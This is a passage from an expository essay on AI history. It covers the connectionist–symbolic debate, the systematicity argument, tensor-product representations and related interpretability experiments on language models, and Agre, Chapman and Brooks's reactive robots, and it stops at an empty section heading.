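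This is direct evidence that a language model can extend a word pattern without following a stored rule, as Rumelhart and McClelland had suggested. The evidence comes from one fairly old model and one small part of English, and it does not show how people extend such patterns. Looking back at the 1986 network after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) wrote that it was not clear who had "won" the debate, but that researchers had absorbed the network's core ideas and many had moved from studying abstract rules to studying the statistics of language.

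### How the majority changed sides

AI researchers changed their minds about neural networks because of results in image recognition, not the debate over past tenses. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labeled examples. Each program could make five guesses per photograph, and it counted as an error if none was right. A neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto had an error rate of 15.3 percent. The runner-up, which relied on visual features that people had designed, had an error rate of 26.2 percent. Within a few years almost every leading entry was a neural network, and by 2015 the best one made errors on less than 4 percent of the photographs.

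*Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) traced the rivalry through citations in more than 27,000 scientific articles. Symbolic and connectionist researchers formed largely separate groups in its map of which authors were cited together. Symbolic authors dominated the citations for decades after the mid-1960s, but connectionists later overtook them by a wide margin. The separation suggests that many researchers on each side paid little attention to the other. Citations measure attention, so they cannot show whether people left symbolic AI because its methods had failed or because their colleagues were leaving.

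Cardon and colleagues argue that large collections of data and faster computers made the revival possible. The past-tense network supports this. It took 260 hours of computer time to train, and Rumelhart and McClelland estimated that letting it produce unrestricted answers throughout training would have taken more than three years. Krizhevsky's network had about 60 million weights, nearly 300 times as many as the past-tense network, and trained in less than a week on two graphics processors made for video games. A comment on the online essay *The Perceptron Controversy* argues that large networks would have been unaffordable twenty years earlier, because they need many circuits working at once and early computers were built to reuse a few circuits to save money. This is plausible, so better treatment of Rosenblatt's followers would probably not have produced a modern image recognizer in the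 1970s, though it might have led to backpropagation sooner.

Neural networks won in 2012 because they could make better use of processors that their competitors could also buy. A larger network trained on more pictures learned better features, while hand-designed features stayed the same. Funding does not explain the victory, because Hinton's group was small and out of fashion, and the big money came afterward, when Google bought the group's new company in 2013.

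These events also count against a principle in Olazaran's earlier doctoral thesis. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) argued that a theory's technical superiority results from winning a scientific controversy, so it cannot be the cause. This fits the 1970s fairly well, when researchers treated a conjecture as settled and looked no further, but it fits 2012 badly, because a minority then won a competition under rules its rivals had accepted, using photographs whose correct labels the organizers had kept secret.

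The contest was strong evidence that learning visual features worked better than designing them, and so evidence against the engineering claim, at least for vision. It provided little evidence about logic or planning, because no one had entered a system that depended on them. Researchers who gave up on symbolic methods after 2012 were going beyond the evidence, as had those who gave up on networks after 1969. The later group's bet turned out much better, because similar networks overtook the older methods in speech recognition and translation within about five years.

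## Whether neural networks combine ideas as symbol systems do

A neural network can sort photographs without keeping track of who did what to whom, but understanding a sentence requires it. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made this requirement the basis of a general case against neural networks. They argued that networks cannot explain how people build thoughts out of parts. If they were right, the human mind is a symbol system, as Newell and Simon's necessity claim implies.

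### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two toy machines that infer "A" from "A and B." The symbolic machine writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. The expression "A and B" contains the symbol A, and the same rule works for any other pair. In the network, a unit labeled "A and B" excites a unit labeled "A." The labels are only for the reader, and the unit labeled "A and B" has no part that stands for A. To infer "C" from "C and D," the network needs more units and another connection.

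Their main argument runs as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. Symbol systems explain this, because both thoughts consist of the same symbols in a different arrangement.
3. Networks do not explain it, because nothing about a network that can represent one of these thoughts implies that it can represent the other.
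4. The mind is therefore a symbol system, and a neural network can at best describe how the brain implements it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrated the alternative with a phrase book. A traveler can memorize how to say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but native speakers never have such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn were ready to bet that animals rarely have them either. An animal that can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle should also be able to learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger.

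Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why minds are always systematic. They accepted that a network could behave systematically, since engineers can build any symbol system out of network units. Michael Goodale and Salvador Mascarenhas, in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the difference with a language of only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A machine could use this language perfectly with a list of the four. But if every speaker turned out to know exactly these four, the list would not explain why, because a list of three is just as easy to make. Analyzing the language into two names and a relation does explain it.

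The philosophy article *Systematicity redux* summarizes the dilemma this leaves for connectionists. Their theory of the mind is inadequate if they cannot explain systematicity, but if they explain it by building a symbol system out of units, they have not offered an alternative to symbols.

Both of the argument's main premises need qualifying. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves noted that some expressions are not systematic. For example, knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" does not help anyone understand that "the man kicked the bucket" means he died. Symbol systems are also not automatically systematic. If a designer added a rule that only *a* may come first, the system could represent aRb but not bRa. Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that such a rule makes the system more complicated, so symbol systems are systematic "by default." This reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument into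 one about what each kind of system tends to do without special arrangements, and for networks only experiments can settle that.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected to the premise about networks. They pointed out that connectionists had never given up on structured representations and had tried many times to put them into networks.

### Smolensky's tensor products

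The most influential attempt came from Paul Smolensky of the University of Colorado, whose *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (1987) described a way to store symbol structures in the activity of a network. He had begun this work in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn, whose criticism circulated before it was published.

A neural network usually represents a word as a vector, or list of numbers. The easiest way to combine words is to add their vectors, but the sum is the same whatever their order. Suppose cats = (1,0) and dogs = (0,1). Then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both give (1,1) plus the vector for "chase".

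Smolensky's solution also gives each role in the sentence a vector, such as subject = (1,0) and object = (0,1). The network combines a word with its role by multiplying every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector, which produces a grid of numbers called a tensor product. For cats as subject, the top row is 1×1 and 1×0, and the bottom row is 0×1 and 0×0. The network then adds together the grids for all the words. The table leaves out "chase" because it is the verb in both sentences, and uses a slash to separate the top row of each grid from the bottom row.

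| | "cats chase dogs" | "dogs chase cats" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of the words | (1,1) | (1,1) |
| Subject combined with its role | 1 0 / 0 0 | 0 0 / 1 0 |
| Object combined with its role | 0 0 / 0 1 | 0 1 / 0 0 |
| Sum of the two grids | 1 0 / 0 1 | 0 1 / 1 0 |

The two sentences now have different representations, and the network can recover the words. To find the subject, it multiplies each row by the subject vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products. For "cats chase dogs," the top row gives 1×1 + 0×0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0×1 + 1×0 = 0. The result is (1,0), the vector for cats. The same calculation for "dogs chase cats" gives (0,1), the vector for dogs.

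With these vectors, the left column stores the subject, much as a conventional computer would. But the method also works if subject = (0.6, 0.8) and object = (0.8, −0.6). The grid for "cats chase dogs" is then 0.6 0.8 / 0.8 −0.6, and each column mixes the subject and the object. The top row still gives 0.6×0.6 + 0.8×0.8 = 1, and the bottom row gives 0.8×0.6 − 0.6×0.8 = 0, so the subject is still cats. The four numbers contain all the information, although someone looking at them would not see a sentence.

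In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) thought that the information people process often has a useful symbolic description, but that the processing itself mostly consists of weighing many partial constraints at once. He did not want to use networks merely to run symbolic programs, which he thought might become faster and more tolerant of hardware faults but would be "just as brittle."

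Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the parts of a tensor product are not really present in the network. They argued that a network holding the sum does not hold the separate grids for cats and dogs, so those grids cannot cause anything the network does. This objection has some force, because there are endless ways to split any grid of numbers into parts, and most are meaningless. But researchers can test it by changing only the supposed part for "cats" and checking whether the network then behaves as if the sentence were about another animal.

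Another difficulty was that Smolensky had chosen the representation himself. A network that is systematic because its designer made it so does not show that networks tend to be systematic. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists his proposal among several that claimed to meet the challenge, and concludes that it was generally unclear whether they did. Smolensky wrote in 1990 that the learning methods of the time seemed too weak for networks to discover such representations on their own. He added that if they ever did, researchers would still have to explain how the representations worked.

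### A network that practiced combining words

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tried to make a network systematic through training alone. For a 2023 article in *Nature*, they trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, on many made-up languages. Each language had four words for colored discs and three for operations on them. The network might learn from examples that "dax" means a red disc, "fep" means a blue disc and "dax blicket" means three red discs. It then had to work out that "fep blicket" means three blue discs.

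The same words meant different things in the next language, so memorizing them did not help. The network had to work out the meanings from examples, which it received with the question in one long string. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a network practices learning. The network's weights did not change during the final test.

The test languages had three operations, here given English names in place of the invented words:

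- "x thrice" means x three times.
- "x surround y" means x, then y, then x again.
- "x after y" means y, then x.

The examples showed one of the color words only on its own. The questions combined it with the operations.

Lake and Baroni gave the same task to 25 people, who answered about 81 percent of the questions correctly. The network got about 82 percent right and made some of the same kinds of mistakes, such as translating each word into just one disc. Lake and Baroni had trained that version partly to imitate people's answers, which makes the similarity less surprising. GPT-4, the leading language model at the time, got 58 percent. Lake and Baroni reported that another version, trained only on correct answers, was perfectly systematic, and concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

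Goodale and Mascarenhas ran new tests on the version that was supposed to be perfectly systematic. It had correctly interpreted "blue surround blue after blue thrice," where blue was the color shown only on its own. They changed the first word to get "red surround blue after blue thrice," which means blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. They tried this phrase in 4,320 versions of the language that differed only in which word meant what. The network was right in 46 percent, or 70 percent if one accepts a second way of grouping the words. At Lake's suggestion, they also shuffled the order of the examples, which raised these figures to 64 and 86 percent.

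Even the choice of which color to show only on its own affected the results. With the original order of examples, the network got this phrase right 62 percent of the time when that color was green, but 16 percent of the time when it was yellow. Goodale and Mascarenhas also generated 100 random questions. The network answered 51 correctly in every version of the language and 25 in none.

The network did worst on operations slightly outside its training. It had practiced operations that produced two to eight discs, and it could learn a new word for repeating something any number of times in that range, though less reliably for the higher numbers. But it could not learn a word for repeating something nine times, or just once, even when the correct answer was among the examples and it only had to copy it. New networks trained without any operations that produced four discs could not reliably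 learn "four times," although they had practiced with three and five.

The failure with "four times" is the most telling, since a person who understands "three times" and "five times" would hardly struggle with it. However, Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on their new questions, and some of the longer phrases might confuse people too. Their conclusion that current networks with generic designs do not behave systematically also goes well beyond their evidence. They tested one small network and retrained copies of it. The only result for a large language model was the 58 percent from 2023, and a current chatbot can easily repeat a word nine times.

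They are more convincing when they say that Lake and Baroni tested behavior and did not explain systematicity. Lake and Baroni did suggest that children might become systematic because many everyday tasks give them practice in combining ideas. This would explain systematicity only if practice reliably led to a general ability, and in this network it did not.

### What behavior can show

Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, argue more broadly that the way people combine ideas, produce new sentences and learn from a few examples is no longer good evidence for symbols in the mind. Psychologists had inferred from this behavior that the mind uses symbols, but modern networks do similar things without any built-in symbols. Rumelhart and McClelland had made the same kind of argument about children who say "comed."

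Some of the evidence is anecdotal, such as a language model that wrote a proof in Shakespearean verse that there are infinitely many primes. But Griffiths and colleagues also cite a finding that about 67 percent of the sentences written by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training text, which a system that only repeated stored phrases could not achieve. They add that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed. For example, both people and language models judge the logic of an argument less accurately when they already have an opinion about its conclusion.

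Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that changes in capitalization or spelling can still alter a model's response in unexpected ways, and that language models learn from trillions of words, while a child needs perhaps 10 to 100 million. The networks also learned from language, mathematics and computer code, which are themselves symbolic systems. The researchers therefore suggest that symbols describe the problem a mind has to solve, even if the mind solves it by other means.

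Training data limits what we can learn about systematicity from language models. A model may be systematic because the people who wrote its training text were, but this does not explain why people are. Children also learn from systematic speakers, so one might explain their systematicity the same way. But that explanation would not cover animals without language, if Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that such animals are systematic too.

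If neural networks produce systematic behavior by forming symbols internally, their success is not evidence that a mind can do without symbols. Griffiths and colleagues recognize this possibility and call for more research on what happens inside the networks.

### Symbolic formulas in place of a network's encodings

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for tensor products in networks that nobody had designed to contain them. Smolensky was one of the researchers, and R. Thomas McCoy had also worked on the paper with Griffiths. Their method has four steps:

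1. Train a network on a task, or take an existing one, and record the vectors with which it encodes its inputs.
2. Propose what the parts of each input are and what role each part plays. In the list Q, M, Z, the parts are the letters and the roles might be their positions.
3. Fit a tensor product formula to the recorded vectors. A computer program finds the vectors for parts and roles, plus one fixed transformation of the result, that match the network's encodings most closely.
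4. Put the formula's output in place of the network's own encoding, let the rest of the network run, and check whether it still gives the right answer.

They began with small networks that reversed lists of up to six letters. When each role combined a letter's position from the left and from the right, the formula could replace the encoding in ten separately trained networks with accuracy never below 99.98 percent. They then tried four network designs on three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its two ends. Average accuracy was above 99 percent for eleven of the twelve combinations of design and task, and 97.3 percent for the other.

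A flexible enough formula can fit almost anything, so the failures matter as much as the successes. A formula that ignored order did badly on all three tasks. So did one that identified each letter's role by its two neighbors, much as Rumelhart and McClelland had encoded the sounds of verbs. It did badly even though it had 729 roles and the successful formula had only 21. But when the researchers trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, which doesn't depend on their original order, the formula that ignored order worked well. The networks had apparently learned to encode the structure their task required.

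The researchers next examined seven large language models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They found that a model's encoding of the period at the end of a sentence contains much of the sentence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that encoding, then gave the network one computed by the formula instead. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet," the network made no mistakes with either encoding.

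Those tests show that the information is present, but not that the language model uses it. The most detailed test of whether a model uses it was on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with six tasks: arithmetic, logical syllogisms, predicting the output of short computer programs, and three ways of rewriting a sentence. The researchers left the instructions unchanged but replaced the model's encodings of the problem, in all 25 layers, with encodings computed from their formulas. The roles in the formulas were specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object." Accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task.

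They also changed single parts, the test needed to answer Fodor and McLaughlin's objection. They gave the model the problem −2 + 3 × −4, whose answer is −14, then subtracted the formula's term for 3 in its position and added the term for 8. The model then usually answered −34, the solution to −2 + 8 × −4. In a sentence about economists who stopped some polite tourists, they moved "polite" from the object to the subject, and the model continued as if the economists were polite. Moving adjectives worked 98 percent of the time. Across 31 kinds of change, the average success rate was about 90 percent.

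Fodor and Pylyshyn required that the physical counterparts of symbols cause a system's behavior, and these edits are good evidence that this model meets that requirement. Each edit changes every number in the vectors concerned, so the parts are not stored in separate places. To change a word's role, the researchers usually had to edit the encodings of the other words too. But editing the parts has predictable effects, so the division into parts is not arbitrary.

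Fodor and Pylyshyn had also anticipated a simpler way to encode roles. A network could have one feature for "John as the one who loves" and an unrelated feature for "John as the one who is loved." They objected that nothing would then explain why a system with one of these features also has the other. McCoy and colleagues tested whether networks use such unrelated features by leaving some combinations out when they fitted the formula. For example, the letter C might never appear in third place. If the network encoded "C in third place" as a separate item, the formula could predict its encoding no better than chance. With three missing combinations, there are six ways to match the letters to the empty places, so chance would be one in six. The formulas did much better than this for all the networks except one small transformer and GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

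This undermines the premise that networks lack the structure needed for systematic thought. But it does not fully meet the demand for an explanation, because McCoy and colleagues studied the encodings and not how the networks produce or process them. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's terms, the researchers found structured expressions but did not identify the rules that operate on them. They also chose the roles by hand, in small and orderly subjects where the appropriate roles were fairly clear.

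### Nilsson's forecast and the necessity claim

In his 2007 paper defending Newell and Simon's hypothesis, Nilsson predicted that if a system its builders call non-symbolic could ever prove theorems, make plans and summarize news stories, the best explanation of how it worked would be that it used symbols.

The condition has now been met. Nothing in the design or training of language models explicitly encourages them to use symbols, but Keller and Eisenmann report that these models reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have to write proofs. Software agents plan and carry out long tasks, and people commonly use chatbots to summarize the news.

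It is less certain whether symbols are the best explanation. The experiments on GPT-OSS support Nilsson for syllogisms, arithmetic and simple programs, which are simpler tasks related to theorem proving. McCoy and colleagues did not test long proofs, plans or summaries. Summarizing news requires judging what is important, and it is much harder to say what the parts and roles in that judgment would be.

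Nilsson's forecast is also partly right for a simpler reason. Models that solve hard problems usually write out intermediate steps as text and then read them back. The words in that text are symbols in Newell and Simon's sense, if one accepts that a model's words refer to things. A model combined with the text it writes therefore comes close to being a symbol system, whatever goes on inside the network.

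These results weaken language models as a counterexample to the claim that intelligence requires symbol processing, because the edits show that at least one such model relies on something like symbols. They also make the claim easier to test, because a proposed formula can fail, as many of McCoy and colleagues' did. The evidence still covers only tasks that people have long described with symbols. The networks that sorted letters did not encode the original order because the task did not require it, and an intelligent system might have whole areas of skill in which symbols are also unnecessary.

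### Implementing symbols or approximating them

Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that a network with this structure implements a symbol system, as a computer chip implements a program. McCoy and colleagues prefer Smolensky's view that networks only approximate symbol systems. They point out that changes to single parts worked 90 percent of the time, whereas such changes would always work in an exact symbol system.

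Their other evidence comes from the periods at the end of more complicated sentences. The network that reconstructed these sentences got 71 percent of them exactly right from the middle layer of GPT-OSS and 96 percent from the formula's version, even though it had never seen the formula's output in training. McCoy and colleagues think the model's encodings follow the symbolic pattern with some noise and the formula gives the same pattern without the noise.

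A network could combine ideas as symbol systems do even if some of the edits failed. Some may have failed because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles. Computer chips are also imprecise, since their voltages are never exactly at the levels that stand for 0 and 1. We still say that a chip implements a program, because each circuit pushes its signal back toward the proper level and so removes small errors before they build up. Researchers could test whether a network does this too by disturbing an encoding slightly and measuring whether later layers correct it.

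They could also test whether the deviations from the formula are useful. On the six tasks with GPT-OSS, removing them made little difference, which suggests that they were mostly noise. But those tasks have exact answers. If a model with cleaned-up encodings became worse at recognizing irony or choosing a natural phrase, the deviations would be part of how it works, and a purely symbolic description would be incomplete. McCoy and colleagues expect to find this but have not shown it.

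The rules matter as much as the encodings. A system that implements a rule about objects of sentences should apply it to any noun, including one it has only seen as a subject. In 2020 Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained networks to translate sentences into logical formulas. The networks often made mistakes when a noun such as "hedgehog" was an object but had appeared only as a subject in training. Similarly, when the language model GPT-J turned adjectives into nouns, its choice between "-ity" and "-ness" depended on how often it had seen particular words. Both results favor the view that networks only approximate symbolic rules, but the networks tested were older and much smaller than today's. To repeat the hedgehog test on a current language model, researchers would have to train it on text that never uses "hedgehog" as an object.

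## Pengi and Rodney Brooks's robots: acting without a model of the world

Connectionists and their critics both assumed that a mind represents the world, but they disagreed about how. In the second half of the 1980s, several researchers at MIT asked how much a machine has to represent to act sensibly. Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game without making plans. Rodney Brooks built robots that moved around offices and over rough ground without a central model of their surroundings. All three were reacting against the method used for Shakey, in which a program builds a model, makes a plan and only then moves.

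### How Pengi played

In the arcade game Pengo, the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks. Spector explains in *Situated Activity* that bees chase the penguin and kill it if they get close enough, and that both the penguin and the bees can kick blocks to make them slide. A sliding block can kill a bee. In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) accepted that people often make plans but argued that underneath any planning, a person is always deciding what to do now.

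Pengi kept track of "the-bee-I-am-chasing," which could be a different bee from one moment to the next, whereas a conventional planner would give each bee a permanent name, such as BEE-34. Pengi's visual system located the bee it was chasing and checked, for example, whether the bee was running away. A fixed logic circuit with no memory of its own then chose the next move.

Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, describe a position in which no block is in line with the bee. If the penguin kicks one block to the right, it will hit a second block and stop directly in line with the bee. The penguin can then walk around the first block and kick it at the bee. A planner would write down four steps (go to the block, kick it, go to its other side, kick it again) and would have to keep checking that nothing had spoiled the plan. Pengi had a response to each pattern on the screen:

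- If a block next to the penguin is in line with a bee and nothing is in the way, kick it.
- If such a block is nearby, move toward it.
- If no block is in line with a bee but a second block could stop one there, go to the first block and kick it.

These responses can produce the same four moves as a plan. A planner makes the last kick because it has reached step four, whereas Pengi makes it because the block is now in line with the bee. If the bee moves away partway through, Pengi responds to its new position. Pengi's behavior does reflect some foresight, since the third pattern matters only because of what will happen after the kick, but Agre and Chapman supplied that foresight when they chose the patterns. They reported that Pengi played "a pretty decent game" and regularly did silly things in situations they had not yet wired it for.

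The AI researcher Matthew Ginsberg objected that a machine with a ready response to every situation would need a circuit that grew exponentially with the number of its sensors. In reply, Chapman (1989) described Blockhead, a program that copies a stack of labeled blocks, in *Penguins Can Make Cake*. Forty-five blocks can be arranged in about 10<sup>56</sup> ways, but Blockhead's central circuit had only 152 logic gates. Blockhead kept a few markers on the image, such as one on the block to copy and one on the top of the pile covering the block it needed. It didn't matter which other blocks were in that pile, because Blockhead moved them all to the table.

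This answers the charge of combinatorial explosion well for tasks in which only a few things matter at a time. But Chapman had worked out in advance which things mattered, and Blockhead read the blocks' positions and labels directly from the simulation instead of finding them in a picture. Chapman conceded that Pengi was limited to its game, did not improve with practice and could not recognize some kinds of new situation.

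Agre and Chapman still thought plans were useful. They gave three people who did not know the area one-sentence directions to a Boston subway station. The directions left out a fence, a parking lot and a missing street sign, but all three found the station. Agre and Chapman concluded that a plan is more like advice than like a computer program, because its user has to work out on the spot what it means. This is a convincing account of how people use directions, but it relies mostly on the user's intelligence, which Pengi did not have.

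### Brooks's layers

Brooks wanted a physical robot that could keep up with a changing world. The website A History of AI traces his idea to a trip to Thailand, where he watched insects cross complicated terrain with almost no brain. In his subsumption architecture, which he introduced in 1986, the designer divides the control system into layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behavior. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, describes the three layers of his first robot, Allen:

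1. **Avoid.** Every sonar echo counts as a push away from the object that caused it. The push weakens with the square of the distance, so an object one meter away pushes four times as hard as one two meters away. The robot adds up the pushes and moves in the resulting direction if the total is large enough. A separate reflex stops it when something is right in front of it.
2. **Wander.** About every ten seconds, this layer picks a random direction. It adds this direction to the pushes from obstacles and sends the result to the motors in place of the avoid layer's own command.
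3. **Explore.** This layer uses sonar to find a distant place and sets a heading toward it, which replaces the random direction from the wander layer. Obstacles still push the robot off course, so the layer measures the robot's actual movement and corrects the heading.

Suppose the wander layer sets a heading of due east, written (1, 0), where the first number is movement east and the second is movement north. The avoid layer responds to a box to the northeast by adding (−0.4, −0.4). The sum is (0.6, −0.4), so the robot veers southeast, away from the box. If the explore layer then replaces the wander layer's heading with due north, (0, 1), the new sum is (−0.4, 0.6), and the robot passes the box on the other side. The explore layer contains no instructions for avoiding boxes because the avoid layer's push is still added to the heading.

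Each layer consists of simple devices that switch among a few states and send messages to one another along wires. A higher layer overrides a lower one by replacing the message on a wire with its own, which Brooks called suppression. In the version he described in 1990, suppression lasted for two clock ticks of about 0.04 seconds each, so the lower layer took over again almost at once unless the higher layer kept sending messages.

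Brooks tested each layer on the robot before adding another, and he did not change the finished layers. Slides published by IEEE (2021) list the eight levels of competence he planned, which start with avoiding objects and end with making plans to change the world and reasoning about how objects behave.

### Allen, Herbert and Genghis

Allen could sit in the middle of a room until someone came near and then move away without hitting anything. Herbert, a later robot, went into people's offices at MIT and took empty soda cans from their desks. Its behaviors sent no messages to one another. One behavior used a laser to find a can and drove the robot until its arm faced the can. The arm started to move when its own sensors showed that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when anything broke a beam of infrared light between its fingers. If a person handed Herbert a can, it would therefore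 take the can and pull back its arm as if it had found the can itself.

Genghis had six legs and weighed one kilogram. Brooks's team added layers to its program that let it stand, walk, adjust to uneven terrain, lift its feet over obstacles and follow people by detecting their body heat. No part of the program recorded the position of the whole body, or even of a whole leg.

These were impressive results for such small computers, but the robots were not equally dependable. In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, Gat (1998) calls Herbert very unreliable and reports that there is no record of it ever retrieving a can without a fault.

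### Brooks's larger argument

Brooks thought that a robot should usually look at the world rather than consult a stored description of it. His slogan was "the world is its own best model," because the world is always up to date and contains every detail. Under his physical grounding hypothesis, a system had to get all its knowledge from sensors and express all its goals in physical action, so typed input and output were not enough. Like Newell and Simon, he said that his hypothesis should be tested against evidence.

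Brooks supported his view with the history of evolution. By his dates, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects 450 million years ago. Humans reached roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing is less than 5,000 years old. Since moving and sensing took most of that time to evolve, he inferred that they are the hard part, and that language, reasoning and expert knowledge must be "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available."

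Discussions of this work often run together three different claims:

- Simple actions, such as walking and avoiding obstacles, need no internal model of the world.
- Researchers should build simple creatures first and work up to human intelligence.
- General intelligence requires a body.

A person can accept any of these claims without the others. The claim about simple actions does not conflict with Newell and Simon's hypothesis, which concerns intelligence of human scope.

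### Whether simple action needs a model

Genghis shows that a machine can walk over rough ground without a central model of its body. But robots often do better with some memory. Gat points out that a smooth wall can reflect sonar away from the robot, so the wall seems to vanish. A robot that relies only on its current readings may then drive into the wall, but remembering the wall from a moment ago would prevent this.

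Insects also keep internal records. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf let desert ants walk ten meters from their nest to some food and then glued stilts to their legs. On the way home, the ants walked about 15 meters before they started searching for the nest. Ants whose legs the researchers had shortened started searching after about six meters. The ants apparently used something like a count of their steps to record a distance they could not see.

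Brooks's own robot Toto built a map. When it found a new landmark, such as a wall or corridor, an unused piece of its program became the marker for that place and formed links to the markers for neighboring places. To reach a goal, Toto spread a signal from the goal through these links. This was still a map, although Brooks stressed that no central program held it. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his later statement that he had never ruled out partial models of the world, only the traditional kind with explicit goals and a symbol for every object. That narrower position is well supported, though much less radical than his slogan. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, even argued that the systems were symbolic.

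### Kirsh on tasks that need concepts

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh agreed that the approach could go surprisingly far. His example in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991) is a jigsaw puzzle. The player can tell whether a piece fits by looking at it and trying it, and a correct move never causes trouble later. Planning ahead is unnecessary because the puzzle contains enough information to guide each move.

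Kirsh doubted that 97 percent of human activity was like this. To make tea for guests, someone has to know how many are coming, put out enough cups and arrange the tray so that nothing tips over on the way to the parlor, and they can't work these things out just by looking at the kettle. A person who hears that a friend has broken both legs will expect to see crutches, and so can recognize the friend from far away. Other tasks require predicting what people will do, taking precautions against distant dangers or following a recipe written from someone else's point of view.

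In Kirsh's view, such tasks need concepts. Someone with the concept "red" can recognize what red things have in common and consider whether something else might be red too. This is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn called systematicity. Concepts also help people apply a skill to new objects. A controller that finds soda cans by looking for a red streak does not help a robot find a coffee cup.

Kirsh then asked what a household robot would need to choose a midnight snack. A simple robot could open the refrigerator and choose according to its strongest current drive. But a person might turn down a bad breakfast in return for a voucher for a good lunch, which requires comparing a meal that is present with one that is not. Brooks could answer that such reasoning is too slow for most real situations. Kirsh replied that people choose among dozens of words within a fraction of a second when they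 speak, so using concepts can be fast.

His examples do not prove that these problems can be solved only with concepts, and he admitted that the percentage depends on how one counts activities. Still, he identified the right obstacle, since none of the robots Brooks described in 1990 came close to performing such tasks.

Brooks chose his title to make the point that an elephant's intelligence is worth studying even though elephants don't play chess. He was right, and a robot as capable as an elephant would be a great achievement. But it would not be a counterexample to the necessity claim, which concerns human-level intelligence.

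### Vacuum cleaners and planners

Brooks's approach found a large market in vacuum cleaning, a job that suits it. iRobot, one of the companies Brooks founded (Wladawsky-Berger 2026), launched the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002. The first Roombas had no map. They combined behaviors such as moving in a spiral, following a wall and turning away after a bump, and they eventually covered most of the floor. Cleaning the same spot twice does no harm, so mistakes only wasted time. Even for vacuuming, though, a model of the room proved useful. In 2015 iRobot added a camera and a map to its top Roomba so that it could clean in straight rows and return to places it had missed.

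Adding layers was not enough to build more ambitious robots. Gat quotes a critique by Hartley, who had found that higher layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so a small change to the vehicle could mean redesigning the whole controller. Hartley also found that very similar sensor readings could call for different actions, depending on what the robot was doing.

Gat's colleagues had more success with Tooth, a small robot finished in 1989, whose higher layers gave advice to the lower ones instead of replacing their output. It collected foam coffee cups and ran dozens of trials without failing. But no one could give Tooth a different job without rewriting its program. At about the same time, three groups arrived at similar solutions to this problem:

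| Component | What it does | What it keeps in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Runs fast behaviors, such as following a wall | As little as possible |
| Sequencer | Chooses the next behavior and responds when one fails | What has happened so far |
| Planner | Carries out slow calculations, such as searching for a route | Predictions about the future |

One of these designs came from Jonathan Connell, who had programmed Herbert. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), Brooks dismissed putting symbolic reasoning on top of a reactive system, saying this only pushed the limits of the reasoning a little further away. Chapman thought such hybrids combined the worst features of both approaches. Both judgments were wrong as engineering forecasts, because by 1998 Gat could call the three-layer design the de facto standard. Robot builders kept Brooks's fast connections between sensors and motors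 but rejected his case against planners.

### Whether research should start with simple creatures

Brooks thought AI researchers who started with human reasoning were like engineers of the 1890s who get a brief ride on a modern airliner and then try to copy it without understanding how it flies. He also treated the time evolution took as a measure of difficulty, but it is a poor one because evolution was not directed toward producing reasoning. Brooks mentioned another interpretation, that progress sped up once animals had symbols, so researchers could start with those. He rejected it because robots that used symbols performed worse than his, which was fair evidence about robots but not about reasoning.

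Brooks did not follow his own order for long. In 1993 his group began work on Cog, a robot with a humanlike upper body, without first building anything like a reptile or a dog. AI as a whole developed in nearly the opposite order, with language models learning to write proofs and programs while robots were still clumsy. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* (2026) contrasts AI that can design new molecules with robots that can't hold a pipette. So Brooks was largely right that moving and sensing are harder to engineer than they look, but wrong to conclude that machines had to master them before they could reason.

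### What robots can do in 2026

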